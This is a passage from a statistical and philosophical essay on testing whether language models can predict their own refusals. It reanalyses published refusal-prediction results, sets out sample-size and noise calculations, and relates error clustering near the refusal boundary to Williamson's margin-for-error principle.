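m + e(1 − 2m)

The table applies this to the log-odds scale of the invented data set.

| Distance | Refusal rate on the yes side | Perfect self-knowledge, scored against one response | σ = 1, scored against usual behaviour | σ = 1, scored against one response |
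|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% | 7% | 22% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 3% |

With 100 reports per bin, the perfect reporter would be 6.0 standard deviations from a flat line in the trend test, further than the 5.6 in the earlier clustering example. When p = 1/2, the formula gives 50% for any e, so scoring against one response can't measure self-knowledge at that point.

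Refusals vary enough between runs to make accurate self-reports look wrong. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew at least two of refusal, partial answer and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the majority of five runs 90.3% of the time. If a model always predicted its majority response correctly, scoring it against a single response would therefore have made it seem wrong about one time in ten, or slightly more, since the five runs included the response being checked.

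### The refusal-prediction study

Gondil tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B on requests about ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The 300 requests covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5), and each came with two paraphrases. For each wording, the model predicted whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and responded to the request in a separate conversation. A classifier labelled the responses, counting partial refusals as refusals.

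Gondil grouped the requests by refusal rate. For each group, the table gives the percentage of correct predictions, d′ (how well the predictions separate refusals from compliance) and c (negative when the predictions lean towards refusal).

| Model | Overall | Refused 0–20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 | 3.51 | −0.42 |
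| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Accuracy was mostly much lower in the two middle bands, which Gondil calls "leaning safe" and "leaning harmful". GPT-5.2's d′ also fell, from 1.78 in the lowest band to 0.51 in the next. Gondil suggests that models have only partial access to what safety training taught them, and that this access is weakest at the boundary. Gondil also accepts that variable behaviour is harder to predict, so the drop is not necessarily a failure of introspection, but doesn't estimate how much of it comes from weak access and how much from variable behaviour.

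### What three responses can show

The calculations that follow are not in Gondil's paper, but they use only its published figures.

With one response to each of three wordings, the measured refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The band from 40% to 60% is therefore empty by design. Gondil found at most one request per model in it and concluded that behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But a request that the model refuses exactly half the time would land in one of the leaning bands 75% of the time and in one of the outer bands otherwise. (The one exception, a question to Sonnet 4.5 about explosives, can't have had exactly three usable responses.)

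In the leaning bands, two of the three responses agree, so a reporter that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can be right at most 67% of the time, compared with 100% in the outer bands. Even a reporter that knew perfectly what the model usually does would therefore be 33 percentage points less accurate in the leaning bands. In the table, accuracy is 13 to 32 points lower in each leaning band than in the outer band on the same side, and outcome noise alone could produce drops that large.

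Part of the problem is that the same responses are used to assign each request to a band and to score the predictions. Suppose a model refuses every request with probability 0.8 and always predicts refusal. If each request is sampled three times, about 51% of requests will draw three refusals, 38% two, 10% one and 1% none. Accuracy in these groups will be 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%, although all the requests are equally far from the boundary.

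The two Claude models scored 75% to 79% in the leaning bands, which a constant prediction can't do, so their predictions must have varied with the wording. If a model refuses two wordings 95% of the time and the third 5% of the time, a reporter that predicts the more common response to each wording will be right 95% of the time. If it refuses all three wordings 65% of the time, the best possible score is 65%. The average refusal rate is 65% in both cases, and one response per wording isn't enough to reliably tell them apart. Each Claude model had 32 to 38 requests in the middle bands, so each made roughly 8 to 13 more correct predictions than a constant guess would give. Their predictions probably reflect some information about how wording affects their refusals.

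The fall in d′ is also weak evidence. GPT-5.2 refused nothing in the lowest band, so it has no hit rate there. The standard correction for extreme rates turns zero hits out of zero into half a hit out of one, which sets the hit rate at 50%. The d′ of 1.78 therefore reflects only false alarms. In the leaning bands, a reporter that makes the same prediction for all three wordings has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ before the correction is zero even if its predictions always match what the model usually does.

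The reported trial counts are slightly inconsistent. Four models with 900 wordings each would make 3,600 trials, but the abstract reports 3,754. The appendix lists 900 for three of the models and 1,070 for Llama, which had extra variants, for a total of 3,770. The remaining gap of 16 is too small to matter much, but because of the extra variants, Llama's refusal rates need not be multiples of one third.

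### Which errors outcome noise leaves unexplained

A useful comparison is a reporter that uses hindsight to choose the best constant prediction for each request. This reporter makes one error on every request with a split result.

| Model | Wrong predictions | Errors from the best constant prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 of 900 | 32–38 | 1–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63 of 900 | 32–38 | 25–31 |
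| GPT-5.2 | 100 of 900 | 75 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 214 of 1,070 | about 20 | about 190 |

GPT-5.2 made about 74 of its 100 errors on the 75 requests with split results, where the constant prediction makes 75 errors. It therefore seems to be less accurate than Sonnet 4 because it refuses less consistently, not because it has worse self-knowledge.

Sonnet 4, by contrast, wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times. More than half of its errors were on requests that it answered in all three wordings, so outcome noise can't explain those errors. The error rate was 20.7% for "likely harmful" requests (level 4), 9.0% for borderline ones (level 3) and about 1% for the other levels combined. Errors that lean one way and become rarer farther from the refusal threshold suggest a threshold shift, although harm level is only a crude measure of that distance.

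Most of Llama's errors come from its lean towards predicting refusal. Its published d′ may also be too high. Together, d′ and c imply that Llama wrongly predicted refusal for 22% of the requests it answered, but the accuracy figures imply at least 31%. That would make d′ at most about 2.8, closer to GPT-5.2's 2.40.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes. When a model predicts that it will refuse and then declines part of the request, its prediction is correct only if partial refusals count.

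### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody seems to have repeated the refusal test on newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the closest later study, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including those two, to predict how often they would show other behaviours, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure from a user. They compared the predictions with measured rates across nine evaluations.

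They also estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given chance variation, by simulating repeated measurements from each model's measured rates and number of responses. They then excluded cases in which chance outweighed real differences. Predictions from a general description had an average correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the typical result was still only 27% of the possible maximum, which is too low for outcome noise to explain.

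The models did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". This raises doubt about the high accuracy in Gondil's study, which had no such comparison. Sonnet 4 appears to have refused 57% of level 4 requests and 0.3% of level 3 requests. If it refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2, the rule "predict refusal at levels 4 and 5" would make about 65 errors, compared with Sonnet 4's 63. Its predictions might therefore reflect a good sense of which requests are harmful, with little knowledge of its own habits.

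*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) studied refusals, but asked four models for general rules instead of predictions about particular requests. It scored the majority of three responses at a temperature of 0, which leaves less room for outcome noise. The models' behaviour still matched their rules only 25% to 80% of the time. In most violations, the model had said it would always refuse but then complied, which is the same direction as the errors of Sonnet 4 and Llama. The test is harsher than Gondil's, though, because most of its prompts were altered versions of harmful requests, and all four models refused these less often than the originals.

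### Better designs

The simplest improvement is to collect many fresh responses to the exact wording of the original prompt and of each paraphrase. This separates the effect of wording, which a model could predict, from chance, which it can't. It also helps to have the classifier label some responses twice. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses in all five runs at a temperature of 0, but the AI judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts.

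The researcher can then score each yes-or-no prediction against the majority of the responses. This removes most outcome noise if there are enough responses to identify the majority. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used repeated responses in a benchmark of 18 models, and one of its examples shows why the number of responses matters. GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading note would not change its answer to an arithmetic problem, but the answer changed in nine runs out of ten, which is very unlikely to be chance.

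In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 had to say which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse a request. Each version was tested with five responses. One instruction produced a single refusal and the others none, so the benchmark marked Opus wrong for choosing another. If all three had the same refusal rate of 1 in 15, exactly one refusal among the 15 responses would occur 38% of the time, and chance would determine which instruction counted as the correct answer.

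Asking for a probability avoids forcing a yes or no about a request that could go either way. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does this for ethical dilemmas, asking a model how likely it is to choose each of two actions after reasoning. Suppose the model states a probability r of refusing, and y is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies. The average squared error is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is outcome noise, which is the same for every reporter. The first term is zero only if r = p, so the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and *Position* (2026) recommends them for comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over repeated samples. If the researcher replaces y with the share of refusals in n responses, the noise term shrinks to p(1 − p)/n. With five responses and p = 1/2, the noise term is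 still 0.05, which is as much as an error of 22 percentage points in r would add.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing how well a simple predictor would do and how much better a perfect reporter could do. Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall behaviour, such as its average refusal rate. The best model's average improvement was 0.147 on a scale that nominally runs up to 1. But for questions about probabilities, predicting the average scores at least 0.75, so even a perfect reporter could improve on it by at most 0.25.

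The upper baseline should be a reporter that knows p for every request. Its error rate, the average of min(p, 1 − p), is the floor, but calculating it from measured rates gives an estimate that is too low. Ushio and colleagues show that this bias shrinks slowly when p is near 1/2 and much faster when it is far from 1/2. For a request with p = 1/2, the true floor is 50%, but the estimate averages 25% with three responses, 41% with 20 and 46% with 100. The researcher can check the estimate by taking the majority prediction from half of the responses to each request and scoring it on the other half. This tends to put the floor slightly too high, because the majority in the first half is sometimes the wrong prediction.

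With both baselines, the researcher can calculate the share of avoidable errors that a model avoids:

(B − E)/(B − F)

B is the number of errors the simple predictor makes, E is the number the model makes, and F is the floor. The published d′ and c imply that GPT-5.2 refused about 360 of its 900 requests and Sonnet 4 about 240, so these are the values of B if the simple predictor always predicts compliance. With the constant prediction as the floor, GPT-5.2 avoided about 91% of the avoidable errors and Sonnet 4 between 85% and 88%, which puts GPT-5.2 ahead, the reverse of their order on accuracy. These shares are rough because a single response to each wording isn't enough to estimate the true floor.

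## How many reports are needed?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. Such a test misses a real effect of that size one time in five, and finds an effect one time in 20 when there is none.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect that is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical chance variation in the estimate. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of estimates to pass that threshold. Quadrupling the number of reports halves the standard error, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many reports. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this reasoning to comparisons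 between two language models. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 independent questions.

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a test with low power also exaggerates the effects it finds. Suppose the true error rate is 20% near the boundary and 5% far from it, and the researcher collects 20 reports in each bin. A standard test of two proportions will detect the difference only 29% of the time. When it does, the observed gap will average 27 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 15.

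### One calculation for each question

For two bins with true error rates p₁ and p₂ and average rate p̄, the number of independent reports needed in each bin is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a near error rate of 20% and a far rate of 5%, the formula gives 76 reports per bin. Fisher's exact test needs about 88. If the near rate is only 12.5%, the gap is half as large and the formula gives 222.

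The same formula works for a threshold shift if the two bins are the two sides of the boundary. Suppose b = 0.25σ and the researcher tests cases at distances of ±0.5σ. The error rates are Φ(−0.25), or 40.1%, for yes cases and Φ(−0.75), or 22.7%, for no cases. Detecting this difference takes about 110 reports per side.

A researcher can show that errors are rare far from the boundary by collecting enough far reports without an error. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of no errors in n reports would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. So 149 far reports without an error exclude a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. The researcher needs this many on each side of the boundary, because λ and γ can differ.

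A plan that allows no errors in 149 reports is fragile, because a reporter with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail it more than half the time. A plan that allows one error needs 236 reports, and the same reporter would pass it 67% of the time.

### Why ten answers are not ten reports

All these figures assume that the reports are independent. Ten answers about one request are not, because they share its topic, its wording and anything else about it that misleads the model. If the model misjudges the request once, it will probably do so again.

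The design effect measures the cost. With m answers per item and a correlation of r between answers to the same item, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

and dividing the number of reports by it gives the number of independent reports they are worth. With 100 requests, ten answers each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 reports are worth about 270. If the model always repeats itself, r = 1 and they are worth 100.

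Each further answer about the same requests adds less information. However many answers the researcher collects, they can't provide more information than a number of independent reports equal to the number of requests divided by r, which is 333 in this example. Asking once about each of 270 different requests would provide as much information as all 1,000 reports.

Even a small correlation matters when m is large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, analysed 8,387 data points about only 63 items. Each data point was one combination of item, model and type of earlier messages, not a single response. The correlation within an item was 0.066, but with about 133 data points per item, the 8,387 data points were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

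Correlations can also be much higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation was 0.74, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Nobody knows whether self-reports behave similarly, so a researcher should estimate r in a pilot. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

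### When repetition is worth it

New items are not always the better buy, because each one has a cost of its own. In a refusal experiment, the researcher might need 20 responses to measure the distance of a new request, while another self-report about an old request takes only one. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats, which in terms of r is

m = √[((1 − r)/r) × (cost of an item/cost of a report)]

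With a cost ratio of 20 and r = 0.3, the best number of reports per request is about seven. A budget of 2,100 responses would cover 100 requests with one report each, worth 100 independent reports, or 77 requests with seven each, worth about 190. With r = 0.74, the best number falls to two or three.

Repetition also helps more when the researcher compares two models, or two wordings, on the same requests. The difficulty of each request then partly cancels out, so the randomness of the answers makes up a larger share of the noise. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this randomness was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers reduced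 this to between two and four points.

For a one-word self-report, the researcher may not need repeats. Miller recommends using the model's probability for each possible answer, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the variation between items. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn the randomness within items into extra variation between them.

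### Items that share a source

Different requests may not be independent either, for example if they share a template or topic. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied this with 100-problem tests of school mathematics. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

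Injection experiments have this problem when they use few vectors. For example, Hahami and colleagues collected 600 answers from ten vectors for each pair of strengths. If answers about the same vector had a correlation of 0.1, those 600 answers would give about as much information as 87 independent ones.

With so few sources, standard corrections for grouped data still give intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups, and false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave "95%" intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Coverage rose to about 93% when Qiu estimated r from separate pilot data and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. The pilot should include several problems from each of at least 15 sources, none of which appear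 in the main test.

The wording of the self-report question is another source of error shared across reports. If an experiment uses only one wording, adding requests makes the estimate more precise for that wording alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, for models used as judges, standard errors that ignored choices such as prompt phrasing were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more data made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

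A sample-size calculation can easily use the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) based its calculation on pairs of results, but its final analysis treated each of the 36 tasks as one observation. The planned power no longer applied, so the paper reported the smallest effect that each comparison could have detected. For one model this was 34.9 percentage points, so an observed effect of 27.6 points was inconclusive.

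None of this matters if the researcher cares only about the requests in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. Claims about a model's self-knowledge are nearly always about accuracy in general.

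### The cost of a noisy distance

Errors in the measured distance weaken any trend, so the experiment needs more reports. If the measured distances have reliability ρ, measurement error multiplies the squared correlation between distance and reporting errors by ρ. For a weak trend, the required number of reports is inversely proportional to that squared correlation, so it grows by a factor of about 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

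The relevant reliability is the reliability among the cases being tested. The trend test for clustering examines each side of the boundary separately, and distances vary less within one side than across both, so reliability is lower. If the distances follow a bell curve centred on the boundary and the overall reliability is 0.8, the reliability within each side is only about 0.59. The experiment then needs 1.7 times as many reports, rather than the 1.25 times implied by the overall reliability, even if the researcher knows the true labels.

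### Near items and far items

The best distance depends on which error the researcher is looking for. The table gives the approximate total number of independent reports, split equally between the two sides, needed to detect each bias with 80% power.

| Bias | At the boundary | At ±0.5σ | At ±2σ | At ±4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift, b = 0.25σ | 200 | 220 | 1,030 | Over 250,000 |
| Blanket bias, λ = 5% and γ = 0 | 3,140 | 2,720 | 560 | 310 |

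Finding the blanket bias takes so many reports near the boundary because errors from reporting noise make it hard to detect there. The power of the boundary test developed by Poyiadzi and colleagues rises with the number of boundary cases and with the gap between the two flip rates, and a gap of five percentage points is small.

A reasonable plan for all these questions is about 110 independent reports per side at around 0.5σ and 160 per side at 4σ or beyond, for a total of 540. The far reports also let a mixture model estimate the lapse rates. Some reports at middle distances would help check the shape of the curve. A pilot has to estimate σ roughly first, since nobody knows in advance which requests lie 0.5σ from the boundary.

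If the only question is whether near and far error rates differ, Neyman allocation gives the most precise answer. It divides the reports between the bins in proportion to their standard deviations. The standard deviation is 0.40 for an error rate of 20% and 0.22 for a rate of 5%, so about 65% of the reports should be near the boundary. The benefit is small, about 140 reports in total instead of the 152 needed with an equal split. *Position* describes a two-step version for unknown standard deviations, which estimates them from a small first sample and then divides the remaining reports accordingly.

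### Simulating a mixture model

No simple formula gives the sample size for a mixture model, because the answer depends on where all the items lie and which patterns resemble each other. Researchers who model human behaviour solve this by simulation, in a procedure called model recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a beginner's introduction to this kind of modelling, with code. For self-reports, the procedure could run as follows:

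1. Start with the planned items, including their distances, the number of reports on each, the correlation within items and the error in the measured distances.

2. Choose parameter values for margin-for-error clustering, uniform noise, a threshold shift and a blanket bias. Give all four the same overall accuracy, so that accuracy can't reveal the pattern, and add a little reporting noise to the last three, as a real reporter would have some.

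3. Generate 1,000 data sets from each pattern.

4. Fit all four versions of the reporting model to every data set, and pick one with the rule planned for the real data, such as the lowest BIC.

5. Make a table with a row for each true pattern and a column for each chosen one. The diagonal shows how often the method identifies each pattern correctly.

6. If a diagonal entry is below 80%, add items at distances where the confused patterns differ, and repeat.

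With 1,000 data sets per pattern, an entry of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The choice of rule limits how often patterns can be identified correctly. In large samples, AIC adds an unnecessary threshold shift about 16% of the time, while BIC does so about 1% of the time with 600 reports. But BIC is more likely to miss a small, real shift.

A method can detect most real threshold shifts and still often be wrong when it finds one. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of threshold shifts but also finds a shift in 10% of the data sets from each of the other three patterns. If all four patterns are equally likely beforehand, only 73% of the shifts it finds are real.

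The parameter values should make the test hard. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 virtual participants for each model, with values drawn from a broad range. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a study of brain responses to sounds, used values that made the competing models' predictions as similar as possible, with correlations above 0.9. If the method can separate the models in that case, it should do better in easier ones. It also makes sense to simulate a few reporters that fit none of the four versions, such as one with fat-tailed noise, to see which pattern the method wrongly assigns them to.

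Simulation is useful for simpler tests too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for comparing several models on the same questions, because standard power software ignores the pairing. The paper also reports that when the correlation within groups was weak, a common type of regression sometimes estimated it as zero and wrongly treated the data as independent.

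### Stopping early and choosing items as you go

A researcher who tests for significance after every batch and stops at the first positive result will raise too many false alarms. With five equal batches and a 5% test after each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% in each test brings that chance back to 5%.

Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever answer it supports. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test when the interval around the estimate is narrower than a chosen width. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten runs each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An experiment that asks about each item only once would probably save less, because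 it has no repeats to drop. The software stops less readily when the measured success rate is below 1%, since stopping early could miss rare successes. Self-report experiments need the same caution because stopping early could miss far errors.

Adaptive designs use early results to decide where to collect the remaining data. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

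For self-reports, an adaptive method could choose requests close to the point where the answers seem to switch. This would locate the threshold efficiently but leave few reports far from it for estimating lapses. Wichmann and Hill found that the placement of the cases strongly affects the reliability of a fitted curve's confidence intervals. A researcher who uses an adaptive method should therefore reserve a fixed number of reports far from the threshold on each side.

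### Testing many models and layers

Suppose a researcher tests for clustering in five models, with distances measured at eight layers of each. If there is no clustering and the 40 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.125%. To keep 80% power for near errors of 20% and far errors of 5%, the researcher then needs 160 reports per bin instead of 76. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/40, the next with 5%/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

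Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring layers. Arawjo makes the same criticism of Bonferroni for comparisons between models that answer the same questions. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* points to resampling methods that account for the overlap. For layers, the researcher could shuffle the reports among the requests on each side of the boundary, recalculate the trend at every layer and record the strongest. After thousands of shuffles, an observed trend counts as significant only if it is stronger than 95% of the recorded ones. It is simpler to use half of the requests to choose the layer and run a single test on the other half.

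These corrections make claims about particular models more reliable. For a claim about language models in general, each model is one observation, so 10,000 reports from each of four models give a sample size of four. If the models are related, those observations are not independent.

### Showing that an effect is absent

To show that a reporter is unbiased, the researcher needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result from an ordinary test is not enough. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the bias is large enough to matter. The researcher chooses the largest bias that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data exclude anything larger in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

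The researcher has to set the limits before collecting the data, or they could widen them until the test succeeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect, which the method should detect. A self-report experiment could do the same by comparing two batches of reports from one model and instructing the model to lean towards "no" in a third.

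If a reporter has no bias, showing with 80% power that its threshold shift is smaller than 0.25σ takes about 120 reports per side at ±0.5σ, slightly more than the 110 needed to detect a shift of that size. Halving the limit to 0.125σ raises the number to about 470.

Showing that an error-rate curve is flat takes more reports. Suppose a reporter's errors are uniform noise at a rate of 10%, and the researcher wants to show that the near and far rates differ by less than five percentage points. The researcher would need about 620 independent reports per bin, eight times as many as for detecting the cluster in the first example.

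## Does clustering near the boundary confirm the margin-for-error principle?

Suppose a researcher collects enough reports and finds clear margin-for-error clustering. Anyone who accepts the margin-for-error principle would expect this, but so would many who reject it. How far the clustering supports the principle depends on the principle's role in Williamson's argument.

### A cold morning

Williamson's target is the idea that some of our states are luminous, meaning that whenever we are in them, we are in a position to know it. Pain and feeling cold are typical candidates. He imagines a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. If dawn is at six, the morning contains 21.6 million milliseconds, and she notices no change from one to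 the next. The argument has four premises:

1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. If she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she does (luminosity).
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later (the margin premise).
4. At noon she does not feel cold.

The example stipulates that she feels cold at dawn but not at noon. Luminosity implies that she knows she feels cold at dawn, and the margin premise then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps 21.6 million times implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the example, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be wrong. Williamson rejects luminosity and concludes that at some point she feels cold without being able to know it.

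Williamson bases the margin premise on safety, the requirement that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that safety alone is not enough, because it rules out false beliefs in similar cases but not a lack of belief. If a person who is slowly warming up stopped believing that she felt cold at the exact moment she stopped feeling cold, she would never have a false belief, and the margin premise would fail at that moment. One could add that whatever she believes at one moment she still believes a millisecond later, but then she would still believe at noon that she felt cold, even though she had warmed up by then.

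Srinivasan fills the gap with a weaker assumption, that when we believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if the person in the story happens to stop believing at exactly the right moment, her last true belief is unsafe, because she could easily have kept believing it a little longer.

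### The premise that a curve can test

An error-rate curve provides evidence about this disposition. A reporter with no bias and no lapses says yes to 54% of cases at x = +0.1σ and to 46% at x = −0.1σ. The 46% measures how strongly it is disposed to say yes just below the boundary, where yes is wrong. A researcher can give a language model many slightly different requests and count the answers, whereas we can only imagine how a person's morning might have gone slightly differently.

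Williamson's own version of the premise, that our powers of discrimination are limited, is harder to test. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) explains that discriminating two things in length means coming to know that their lengths differ. In a long row of rods, each may be too close in length to the next for us to tell them apart, although the first and last clearly differ. If discrimination is a kind of knowledge, a count of errors can't show that it is limited without some further assumption about what knowledge requires. Srinivasan's version mentions only beliefs, so it comes closer to something a researcher can count, though the researcher still has to assume that a model's reports can stand in for beliefs.

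### What the curve leaves open

At x = 0.5σ, an unbiased reporter is wrong 31% of the time. The other 69% of reports are true, but under the margin-for-error principle they are not knowledge either if the margin extends to 0.5σ, because they could easily have been false.

Weatherson describes a case of this kind in *Margins and Errors*. A digital scale has a margin of error of 10 g, and its user has checked this carefully. An object weighs 830 g, the scale reads 839.5 g, and the user concludes that the weight is between 829.5 g and 849.5 g. The belief is true and justified. But a scale that is 9.5 g out could easily have been 10.5 g out, and the range would have missed the true weight. Weatherson concludes that the user does not know the weight is in that range. A tally of right and wrong answers would count this belief as a success.

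Any noisy detector produces the same clustering near the boundary. A warning light with an imprecise temperature sensor will make most of its mistakes near the temperature at which it should come on, and nobody would draw conclusions about knowledge from that. Baltag and van Benthem, who reject the principle, would expect the same cluster as Williamson. The data are equally likely on both views, so they can't favour either. Clustering does count against the view that a model's reports would be accurate right up to the boundary.

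The curve doesn't determine the width of the margin either. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate never quite reaches zero, so requiring a zero chance of error would rule out knowledge altogether, and some higher rate has to count as low enough. Suppose σ = 1 and the true distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If knowledge requires an error rate below 5%, about 41% of cases are far enough from the boundary. If it requires a rate below 0.1%, only 12% are. Srinivasan accepts that our judgements about which cases are similar enough to matter are bound up with our judgements about knowledge, so no purely statistical rule will settle which error rate is low enough.

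### Could the state easily have been different?

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's reasoning fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. This objection seems to fit language models well. After training, a model's refusal rate for a particular request under particular settings is fixed. If the rate is 55%, the model may answer "yes" or "no", but every "yes" about that request is true. A "yes" could be false only about a different request, such as one the model refuses 45% of the time. The error-rate curve combines errors from many requests, and it can't show whether those other requests count as close cases.

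One possible reply is that a lucky guess is not knowledge even when the fact could not have been different. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson, 2004) gives the example of someone who guesses that 193 + 245 = 438. The sum could not have been anything else, but the same guesswork could easily have produced 338. Similarly, a process that gives a true "yes" about one borderline request may give a false "yes" about the next. This seems a good reason to count errors on other requests, but it doesn't justify the margin premise. Berker considers a safety rule that covers similar beliefs as well as identical ones. As the morning warms up, the person's belief changes from "I feel cold" to "I feel coldish", and so on. The conclusion is then that she feels hot at noon, which is true, so there is no contradiction.

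*Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* restricts the principle to knowledge that comes from an inexact observation. Ann looks at a distant clock that shows 12:17 and can't rule out 12:16 by sight. If a truthful oracle then tells her that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16, she can rule out 12:16. A language model may also have other information about itself, such as a system prompt that lists the requests it should refuse.

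De Florio and Fano (2020) argue in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* that Williamson's argument does not work in science, where researchers control the error by measuring it. In their version of the cold morning, many people judge each stage many times, and a stage is cold if most people judge it cold most of the time. Every stage is then either cold or not cold, unless the judgements split exactly in half. This removes what they call the buffer zone, in which a stage is no longer cold but nobody is in a position to know that.

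They also discuss Williamson's related argument against the principle that whenever we know something, we know that we know it. Suppose a researcher's measuring rod is accurate to 1 cm, and the researcher knows that a stick is not 0 ± 1 cm long. In the first step of the argument, the researcher concludes that the stick is not exactly 1 cm long. The next step has to start from a range, but the first produced a single value, so the argument can't continue.

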